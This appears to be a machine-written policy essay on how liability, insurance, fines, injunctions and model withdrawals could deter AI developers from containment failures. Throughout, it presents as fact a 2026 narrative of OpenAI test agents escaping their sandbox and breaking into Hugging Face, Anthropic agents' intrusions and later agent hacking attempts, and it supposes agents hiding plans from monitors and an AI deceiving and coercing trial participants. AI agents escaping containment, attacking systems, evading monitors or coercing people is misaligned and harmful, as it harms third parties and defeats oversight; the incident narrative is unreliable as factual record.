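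Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026, the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported winning bids of just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of its technology and certain other assets. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A judge still has to approve the sales. If victims held court awards of $500 million, the two bids would cover at most about 10% of what they were owed, and secured lenders and bankruptcy costs would normally be paid first. Buyers in such sales usually take the business free of its old debts, so the product can continue while the victims' claims remain against a company that has sold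 its business.

Larger companies can create the same problem deliberately by putting dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries, apparently for this reason. Trout notes that limited assets can occasionally have the opposite effect, because a company near bankruptcy may spend money on safety that would otherwise go to its creditors. But this effect matters little for accidents that are improbable and enormous.

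OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for nearly any incident so far, but not for the worst ones that people worry about. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing for a planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

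### Weil's proposal to charge for the catastrophe early

A court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a much larger danger, the jury would add punitive damages for that danger.

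In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part. Some fall ill and have ordinary claims for their injuries. But the developer has also released a system that would deceive and coerce people to finish a task, and it might have caused worse harm if given a different task. Weil would allow punitive damages for that risk even if no human acted maliciously or recklessly.

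To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million. If the system is likely to cause ten accidents that reveal this risk and lead to successful lawsuits, each jury would add $10 million to its award. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk in instalments it could afford, and could reduce its payments by fixing whatever caused the accidents. These damages would suit an agent that escapes from a test and attacks strangers much better than a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because preventing such escapes would probably also prevent some catastrophes.

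Trout objects that the proposal would require a major change in the law and might violate the Due Process Clause. The *TXO* case helps Weil only a little, because it lets courts count likely harm, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 is far from likely. The proposal is legally safer when there are many revealing accidents. If compensation is $2 million in each case, an extra $10 million is five times the compensation. If only one accident reached a jury, the full $100 million would be 50 times the compensation.

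Trout's other objections are practical. Accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and juries would estimate the risk inconsistently. One jury might put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, making the first award a hundred times the second. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might decide to invest in good lawyers rather than good safeguards. Weil replies that every policy towards catastrophic risk depends on uncertain estimates, and that compensation alone in effect treats the risk as zero. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would have to price the risk before any accident.

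Weil is right that the risk should not be estimated at zero. But if juries' estimates varied a hundredfold, they would bring back the unpredictability that led Justice Souter to limit Exxon's punitive damages. Weil's idea would work better if a legislature or an expert body set the risk estimate and juries decided only whether an accident revealed that risk.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

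Insurance can strengthen a company's incentive to prevent damage that it could never pay for. If a start-up with $50 million in assets has to insure against a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage, its annual premium will be at least $10 million. Containment that halves the risk would save it $5 million a year. Without insurance, the same improvement would reduce its expected payments by only $250,000 a year. The law has to make the insurance compulsory, because a company has little reason to pay $10 million for protection against losses when it could escape most of them through bankruptcy.

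A developer that takes more care saves money on insurance only if the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium. Otherwise insurance weakens deterrence, because the developer has less to lose and no reward for care. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it with inspections, deductibles and conditions, and some policies exclude gross negligence. Such an exclusion preserves the developer's reason to avoid gross negligence, but it may leave victims without compensation. California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages, so the developer has to pay those itself.

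Some evidence suggests that insurance requirements work. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study, which Trout cites, examined a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for small oil and gas companies to use bankruptcy to avoid clean-up costs. The requirement improved small companies' environmental records and cut their production, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but Boomhower studied a different industry.

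Nuclear power offers the most developed model. Each large American reactor carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI incidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be:

- strict, so that victims would not have to prove negligence
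- exclusive to the developer, so that they would not have to work out which supplier or contractor to sue
- capped, so that insurers would be willing to offer cover.

The cap would be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, so it would still increase what the developer had at stake.

Nuclear insurers also act somewhat like regulators. They send engineers to inspect plants, and one insurer run by reactor owners requires its members to join an industry safety body. That body once showed a utility's board and the federal regulator warnings the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI insurer with similar access could have asked to see OpenAI's June alerts before the restart on 7 July.

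The comparison with nuclear power is limited because a reactor's design changes slowly, while a developer may update its models every few weeks. Insurers also have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout expects them to model the causes of accidents instead, as nuclear insurers do. That seems feasible for an agent escaping from a sandbox, but it is much harder for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

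### Government as insurer of last resort

Some losses would be too large even for a pool of insurers. Governments already back private insurers against terrorism losses and have promised to indemnify nuclear operators. For the nuclear indemnity, they charged a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

Trout would make AI developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. Since officials know less than developers, the estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' estimates. The government would pay more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as people expect most of the others to be honest. A developer would still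 want its own fee to be low, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when calculating it. The fees would help pay for safety research.

The fee avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong. It could therefore discourage even risks that would leave nobody, including the government, able to pay compensation. But the fee may be poorly linked to the developer's conduct. Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. Unless the survey also distinguished good containment from bad, a developer could lower its fee only by training a smaller model, just as a nuclear operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

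### How insurers treat AI agents now

Insurers are still deciding whether their existing policies cover escaped agents. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that they were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars. According to 金融界's summary of the report, *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents had led insurers and their lawyers to examine whether they would have to pay if victims sued. Some in the industry worried that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could face claims over their models' behaviour. Insurers might then have to pay under directors' and officers' policies, which cover claims against a company's leaders.

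A victim's own cyber policy usually covers an event such as a break-in by a hacker or a dishonest employee. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing that wording, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker. Cyber insurance premiums worldwide totaled nearly $15 billion in 2025, so a single $200 billion catastrophe would equal more than 13 years of premiums at that rate.

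Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. Lucas (2026) found in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, often without the customer noticing. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead adding explicit cover for AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

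Insurance exclusions for AI have a mixed effect on deterrence. A rich developer without cover has more of its own money at stake and may take more care. A small business that uses an AI agent without cover may be unable to pay the people it harms. Insurers that exclude AI also have no reason to inspect containment, so the private supervision that Trout hopes for is unlikely to develop unless the law requires the insurance.

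### When penalties are too high

Excessive penalties can stop work that is worth doing. Suppose a security test would let software companies make repairs worth $30 million to the public, of which the developer would gain $5 million. If the test carries $2 million of expected harm and the developer must pay exactly that amount, the developer will run the test. If courts mistakenly multiply the damages by ten, the expected bill is $20 million and the developer will cancel. The public then loses a test whose benefits would have exceeded its expected harm by $28 million.

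The problem is worse for AI than for many products because so much of the benefit may go to people who never pay the developer. The problem also depends on whether developers can still take more care. Trout thinks that raising the cap on a developer's liability far above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care, because they would already have bought the useful precautions. Doing less is sometimes the right response. If a test has $50 million of expected harm and $30 million of benefits, the law should discourage it however careful the developer is.

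Protecting developers that meet a high standard is one way to limit overdeterrence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer for oversight. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when customers misuse its models. The protection would not cover harm caused by an agent that escapes during the developer's own tests. This limit is sensible because no customer shares the blame and the developer is best placed to prevent the harm.

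### Fines that discourage disclosure

Heavy fines can also discourage developers from reporting escapes. Suppose a developer finds an old escape that nobody else has noticed. It will owe $5 million if it reports the escape, and has a 10% chance of owing that amount if it doesn't. Reporting therefore costs ten times as much on average as hiding. The developer may even stop searching its old logs. Anthropic found its first three intrusions through such a search.

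Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in 1994 that a regulator can charge an offender that reports itself slightly less than the fine it could expect on average if it hid the offence. If the fine for a hidden escape is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a developer that reports the escape should pay just under $5 million. Reporting is then cheaper than hiding, and the developer still has almost as much reason to prevent the escape. The discount should not reduce the victim's compensation, though, so a developer may still hesitate to report an incident that could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

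In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic took months to tell government agencies about some of its agents' actions. The White House then instructed it and other leading developers to disclose known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. Such an order still needs a penalty for failing to disclose. SB 53's reporting fine is the right kind of penalty, but its $1 million maximum is too low. If a developer had a 10% chance of being fined that amount, hiding an incident would cost it $100,000 on average, probably less than it would spend on lawyers if it reported the incident and a victim sued.

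## Evidence on whether fines change company behaviour

The calculations in the previous section assume that companies weigh a possible fine against the cost of avoiding it. The best evidence that they do comes from water pollution, where a single fine has sharply reduced violations across a state. The evidence on punitive damages and data-protection fines is much weaker. AI companies made several changes after the July 2026 intrusion, but no regulator had publicly fined a developer for a containment failure by early December, so it is hard to attribute those changes to fines.

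### A small fine that made parents later

The best-known evidence against fines comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups per centre rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine applied, and reached about 19 a week in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

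Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. Parents may have felt less guilty once they were paying for the extra time. Or they may have worried that the centre would take drastic action, such as excluding their child, until the fine led them to think that nothing worse would happen.

The second explanation could apply to a company that had feared severe but vague consequences and then learned that the maximum fine was $1 million. But a developer also has to think about lawsuits, investors and future laws, and its lawyers can tell it what the worst outcome might be. The parents' fine was tiny, and they were certain to pay it if they came late. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

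A French town later got the opposite result with a tougher scheme. From January 2013, Asnières-sur-Seine charged late parents an amount that rose with their income and the length of the delay, and it could exclude children in extreme cases. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had also consulted parents and explained the burden on staff, so the charge may not explain the whole drop. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, described the Haifa situation in online surveys, and respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. These predictions are weaker evidence than what parents did, but the Haifa result doesn't hold everywhere.

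### Paper mills that noticed their neighbours' fines

Large American paper mills have to measure their water pollution and report it every month, which makes them unusually easy to study. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used 32,953 monthly observations of 217 mills from 1990 to 1996. It estimated how likely each mill was to exceed its limits with and without a recent fine in its state, allowing for factors such as mill size, season and how often inspectors visited.

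One additional fine reduced mills' violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year. If 2% of mills would otherwise have broken their limits in a typical month, fewer than 0.7% would do so after the fine. Unfined mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they now believed the regulator was serious about enforcement. The effect on other mills faded to about 27% in the second year. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

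The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one. Within the range that Shimshack and Ward observed, making a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1%. A regulator with limited staff might therefore achieve more by imposing regular, moderate fines than by spending years on one enormous case.

Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, as they might have if they had responded to fines by hiding pollution. Employees who falsified the reports also risked prison.

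Other research on pollution supports this. Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded in their review, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the company it targets and at others, and that it also reduces pollution. A white paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) agrees but adds that the effect on other companies seems to fade and to be limited in reach. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* cautions that deterrence cannot fully explain how polluters behave.

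Anthropic and Meta would almost certainly notice a fine on OpenAI, so one fine might influence the whole industry. Mills, however, learn from their monthly measurements whether they have broken the rules, and Shimshack and Ward thought truly accidental violations were unusual. AI developers often don't know that an agent has escaped. Fear of a fine might make them monitor their agents better or just search their old logs less, and either would reduce the number of incidents reported to the regulator.

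### Single penalties and combinations

Paper mills are only one industry. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for research on every kind of corporate offence and found 265 eligible studies. They grouped these by the type of intervention and by whether the study measured offending by individuals, companies or regions. The table gives three of their average correlations for companies, all from studies that compared companies without following them over time. Zero means the intervention made no difference, and a positive number means less offending.

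| Intervention | Estimates averaged | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types combined | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined interventions have an interval that excludes zero. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 58 studies and again found a consistent effect only for combinations. It recommends mixing several kinds of intervention and suggests that consistent inspections with some cooperation or education could help.

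That advice is sensible, but the numbers don't show that combinations work better than punishment alone. The gap between 0.083 and 0.114 is small, the two intervals overlap almost entirely, and six estimates is a very small sample. Largely the same team carried out the 2016 analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

These low correlations are not comparable with the two-thirds reduction at the paper mills, because a fine can prevent most violations and still produce a low correlation. Suppose a fine cuts the share of mills in violation from 2% to 0.67%, and half of the observations come from the period after the fine. The correlation would be only about 0.06, because nearly all mills comply either way.

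The quality of the studies is a more serious problem. Simpson and colleagues found that most studies could not rule out other explanations or establish whether the penalty came before the change in behaviour. For example, if regulators concentrate on the worst offenders, penalties will be associated with more offending even if they deter it. In the few groups of studies where the reviewers could compare designs, experiments showed weaker deterrence than other studies did.

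### States without punitive damages

If punitive damages make companies more careful, states that don't allow them should have more accidents and pollution. Viscusi tested this in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) by comparing Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, which generally didn't award punitive damages, with the rest of the country. Between 1988 and 1992 the four states actually had fewer toxic chemical accidents, at 10.1 per 100,000 people compared with about 13.5 in the other states, though the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, 36% of factories had reduced their toxic discharges.

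Viscusi found no significant deterrent effect after allowing for differences such as income and industry. He proposed abolishing punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. He disclosed that Exxon, which was then fighting the $5 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez*, had supported the research.

Two legal scholars, David Luban and Theodore Eisenberg, objected, and Viscusi answered them in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages* (1998). By his account, Luban's main concern was that national companies may have a single safety policy, so people in Nebraska would benefit from punitive damages in Texas and a comparison of the two states would miss the effect. Viscusi replied that he had chosen local risks such as chemical spills for this reason. He also pointed out that differences between states' workers' compensation systems affect workplace safety, which would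 not happen if companies ignored state law.

A company can respond only to a penalty it can roughly foresee. Eisenberg and his colleagues studied nearly 3,000 trials and concluded that punitive damages were predictable. Viscusi countered that their model explained only about 12% of the variation in whether juries awarded any. Worse, it gave a company no way to tell which of its safety decisions would lead to an award.

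Viscusi's argument about predictability is the stronger one, and the two Florida cases against Tesla suggest that predictability is still a problem. But he accepted that no statistical test can prove that an effect is zero, and a comparison based on four states could easily miss a modest effect. Luban's objection is also much stronger for AI than for chemical spills. OpenAI doesn't train a more careful model for Texas than for Nebraska, and an escaped agent can break into a server in either state. Viscusi's comparison is therefore weak evidence about AI developers.

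### Data-protection fines and security

Data security is more like AI containment than water pollution is. Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, point out that a breach can hurt customers badly while having little effect on the company's own operations, so companies may spend too little on security. An AI developer has the same reason to spend too little on containment when its agents mainly threaten people outside the company.

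The threat of GDPR fines seems to have improved cyber security, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of other causes. The UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes* reports that most of the organisations it studied had improved their security over three years. They were spending more on it, and their boards were giving it higher priority. But hacking was also becoming a more prominent threat, and the GDPR applied so widely that there was no obvious group of similar British organisations to compare them with. According to the report, existing research allows no firm conclusion about the law's effect in the UK.

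*The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) similarly argues that the law encourages better security through both the possibility of high fines and the duty to report breaches, but that their effects are difficult to separate. The publicity may well matter more than the payment. After 25 announcements of GDPR fines, share prices fell by about 1% on average within three days, and in almost every case the company lost far more market value than the amount of the fine. If investors react like this to a containment fine, even a small one could deter companies. However, OpenAI received enormous publicity for the July intrusion without being fined.

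### What AI companies changed after July 2026

The next table lists the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic alongside the legal pressure at the time. The information comes from the companies' own announcements and, for the subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), from CBS News.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Legal pressure around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI stopped the test and went on to improve its monitoring and isolation | No lawsuit over the intrusion |
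| Soon after 21 July | Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and searched its old test runs | No lawsuit over the intrusion |
| August | OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 | State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and EU fines for general-purpose models became possible |
| 9 October | Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations | LASST had sued OpenAI on 29 September |
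| 15 October | Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's | The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR | California sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | California's lawsuit was two weeks old |

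More than a dozen attorneys general made the August request, according to Axios. Meta's public account is too brief to date any change in its practices.

California is the only state known to have sought a civil penalty over the July intrusion, and no court has ruled on its claim. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the suit mainly as an attempt to make OpenAI change its business practices. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have been reacting to a fine on another developer, as the paper mills did, because no other developer had been fined.

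Both companies made their fastest changes before anybody had sued over the intrusion, so the lawsuits cannot have caused those changes. Fear of lawsuits could have, because deterrence depends on what a company expects, and OpenAI's lawyers would have seen the risk as soon as the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

Later changes are no easier to interpret. Anthropic announced the suspension of internet access a few days before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, but the subpoenas could still have influenced the decision. The FTC had begun its investigation in the summer, and Anthropic may have received its subpoena well before the public heard about it. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors came within days of California's lawsuit, but the company must have started negotiating them earlier.

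### Other reasons to take more care

Anthropic's training delay is the hardest change to attribute to fines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models behave as intended).

A rough calculation supports the view that fines alone were not the reason for the delay. If a new model again adds 10% to revenue, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic about $58 million, based on its August 2025 revenue of about $5 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $150 million, so a 5% chance of paying it would cost $7.5 million on average. Revenue has probably grown since, but that would raise the cost of the delay and the maximum fine in proportion. A 5% chance of having to pay for a $1 billion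 disaster, which costs $50 million on average, comes closer to justifying the delay.

Amodei's explanation may be sincere, but it isn't independent evidence. A chief executive facing an FTC investigation has good reasons not to link a safety measure to an earlier failure. Anthropic also had investors to reassure, because it had filed for a share sale in October. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* cites research by Malliouris and a different Simpson on 202 severe American security breaches. The breaches generally made it more expensive for the companies to raise money, but industrial companies, which deal less directly with consumers, were less affected.

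Business customers may have mattered more than ordinary ChatGPT users, because a company that lets an agent work inside its network will want to know that the agent stays within its limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell to such customers, so better containment could pay for itself even if no regulator acted.

Fear of stricter regulation is a good explanation for OpenAI's request to California, given its earlier lobbying against SB 53. By proposing its own amendment, the company could influence the wording and perhaps prevent stricter rules.

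The simplest explanation is that OpenAI learned its repairs had not secured the sandbox, and Anthropic learned its tests had been connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell and little reason to fear a fine, also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. An organisation can evidently make this kind of change without the threat of a penalty.

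Learning and concern probably account for much of the immediate response. They are less reassuring as a long-term safeguard, because OpenAI's responders were already concerned in early July and the company still restarted its tests. The extra care could also fade as people forget the intrusion, much as the effect of a fine on other paper mills weakened in the second year.

Better evidence about fines would require something like the paper mills' monthly reports. Developers could be made to report to a regulator at fixed intervals how many test runs they had carried out and how many times an agent had got past its limits. If California then fined OpenAI, researchers could check whether escapes became rarer at Anthropic and Meta as well. The answer would still be uncertain because there are so few large developers. The regulator would also need to audit the logs, since a developer could improve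 its figures by looking less carefully for escapes.

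## Court orders, personal liability and strict liability

A fine makes carelessness more expensive but leaves the developer to decide how to respond. A court order can require a particular change, such as monitoring every hacking test. Governments can also take a model off the market, and prosecutors can charge a company or its executives. Strict liability makes a developer compensate victims even if the developer was careful, but it adds no punishment.

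### What plaintiffs want judges to order

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing something. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant has broken the law and is likely to do so again, but does not have to show gross negligence. Four lawsuits seek injunctions against OpenAI.

| Plaintiff and filing date in 2026 | Main order sought | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | No new models without independent guardrails, and no ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Back in state court since September. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September |
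| LASST, 29 September | No unauthorised access to computers by OpenAI or its agents | Awaiting trial |
| Four nonprofits, 12 November | A freeze on the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX | Newly filed |
| California, 16 November | Changes to testing, abatement of a public nuisance and surrender of profits | Newly filed |

LASST's request is the narrowest. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hacking is already illegal, so the order would mainly let a judge punish a repetition without a new lawsuit. Even that threat is weak, because courts usually punish only deliberate disobedience, which would not include an escape through an unknown flaw. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum civil penalty of $6,000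 for each day of an intentional, continuing breach of an injunction. A year-long breach would therefore cost at most about $2.2 million, or about an hour and a half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

LASST may not get that far. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the association had not simply spent the resources on litigation. LASST must also prove that OpenAI broke the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says LASST accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's systems. That accusation raises the same problem of intent as a claim for damages.

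The four nonprofits want a much broader order that would freeze frontier AI development. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite later incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they consider it unlawful to develop superintelligence or AI that improves itself. A freeze might be easier to check than a rule about sandboxes, but judges normally fit an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has proved, so a careless test at OpenAI would hardly justify stopping Google's research.

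### Abating a public nuisance

A public nuisance interferes with something a whole community is entitled to, such as clean water. A court can order whoever is responsible to remove it or pay for its removal, which lawyers call abatement. California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

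Abatement deals with a continuing problem, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. That may be why the California Attorney General calls the attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. If the culture was the cause, the danger could have continued after the attack ended. OpenAI would answer that it has since strengthened its monitoring and isolation.

Abatement can cost far more than a fine. In 2014 a Californian judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. An appeal court limited the order to older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. For OpenAI, abatement would probably mean changing its tests rather than paying into a large fund, because a badly designed sandbox is inside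 the company, while lead paint stays on people's walls.

Some courts won't extend nuisance law this far. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

### How a judge could supervise a sandbox

An order to "contain agents securely" might be too vague to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data security programme. The order did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice, so a judge enforcing it would have had to manage the company's security. The decision does not bind Californian courts, but they would face the same difficulty.

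A more specific order could require OpenAI to:

- run its existing monitor during every hacking test
- stop a test if agents take over an internal service
- get an outside expert's approval before restarting.

Each of these duties corresponds to something that went wrong before the attack, and a judge could check compliance from the company's records. But specific orders go out of date. If agents learned to hide their plans from the monitor, OpenAI could obey the order and still lose control of them.

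Judges can appoint experts to help, but technical supervision tends to be slow. In 2002, the court that approved remedies in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft provided for a committee of three experts to check compliance. Microsoft took so long to produce adequate technical documentation for its competitors that the supervision, due to end in 2007, lasted until 2011. An AI developer could replace its models many times during nine years of supervision.

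An order can still be useful because it makes the next fine much larger. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 FTC order. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, three times the usual maximum share under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida's case has moved furthest, though mostly through arguments about which court should hear it. A federal judge returned it to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later the state asked a judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. The request covers Sam Altman as well as OpenAI (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker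 and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed to be restrained. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still oppose an order that binds it alone and lets its rivals overtake it. Altman's public statements therefore show less agreement with Florida than the motion suggests.

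A court would also have to decide whether the remedy fits the lawsuit. Florida sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the attack on Hugging Face came a month later. An order to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida is much closer to the original claims than one controlling research in San Francisco. The motion cites the attack and several later discoveries about OpenAI's agents, including access to an Australian health statistics website. Those incidents strengthen the case for some supervision, but a judge would need to decide what counts as an independent guardrail and who should approve it.

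### Giving up the profits

Disgorgement takes away what a defendant gained by breaking the law. California and Florida both want it from OpenAI. A 2023 statute lets California's Attorney General seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases, but private plaintiffs like LASST generally cannot.

It is hard to say what OpenAI gained from the July test. The experimental model behind most of the attack was never meant for sale, and breaking into Hugging Face did not raise the agents' scores. The clearest gain is the money OpenAI saved by not monitoring the test. If that was $500,000, the invented figure used earlier, disgorgement would cost OpenAI only that amount.

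Disgorgement is also a poor deterrent by itself. It makes the payment equal to the gain, so by Becker's reasoning it deters only if the company is certain to pay. With a 5% chance of paying, a developer that saved $500,000 by skipping the monitor would expect to give back $25,000.

Ordering a company to surrender its profit works better against misleading advertising. Suppose OpenAI's assurances about secure testing persuaded 100,000 Californians to pay $20 a month for a year. OpenAI would have received $24 million from them, and a court could order it to surrender the profit. Even the full $24 million is much less than the $250 million maximum civil penalty for misleading the same number of people.

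A developer would have more reason to fear an order to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete algorithms it had built from users' photos without proper consent. A court might consider a similar order if OpenAI had trained a model on the private code its agents took from Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

### Taking a model off the market

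On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The government did not have to prove negligence or loss. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

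The cost of a withdrawal depends on the models' share of the company's revenue. A 19-day withdrawal would cost as much as the EU's usual maximum fine of 3% of turnover if the models earned 58% of revenue. If they earned 20%, and none of their customers switched to Anthropic's older models, the loss would be about 1% of annual revenue. Even on Anthropic's August 2025 revenue of about $5 billion a year, that is $52 million, 52 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The loss would be higher if some customers left for good.

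A withdrawal also takes effect immediately, whereas Italy's case against OpenAI took more than three years from the data breach to the court decision annulling the fine. A company gets its money back when a court annuls a fine, but restoring Anthropic's models could not make up for 19 days of lost sales. Anthropic's customers also lost the use of the models, although they had done nothing wrong. A government that can impose such large losses without a trial should at least have to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal.

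Withdrawing a model from sale would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model behind it had never gone on sale. A government could still influence testing by threatening to block all of a developer's releases until it repaired its sandbox. Blocking releases would affect the developer's commercial plans far more than a $1 million fine, and officials would not have to decide how negligent the developer had been.

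### Suing the chief executive

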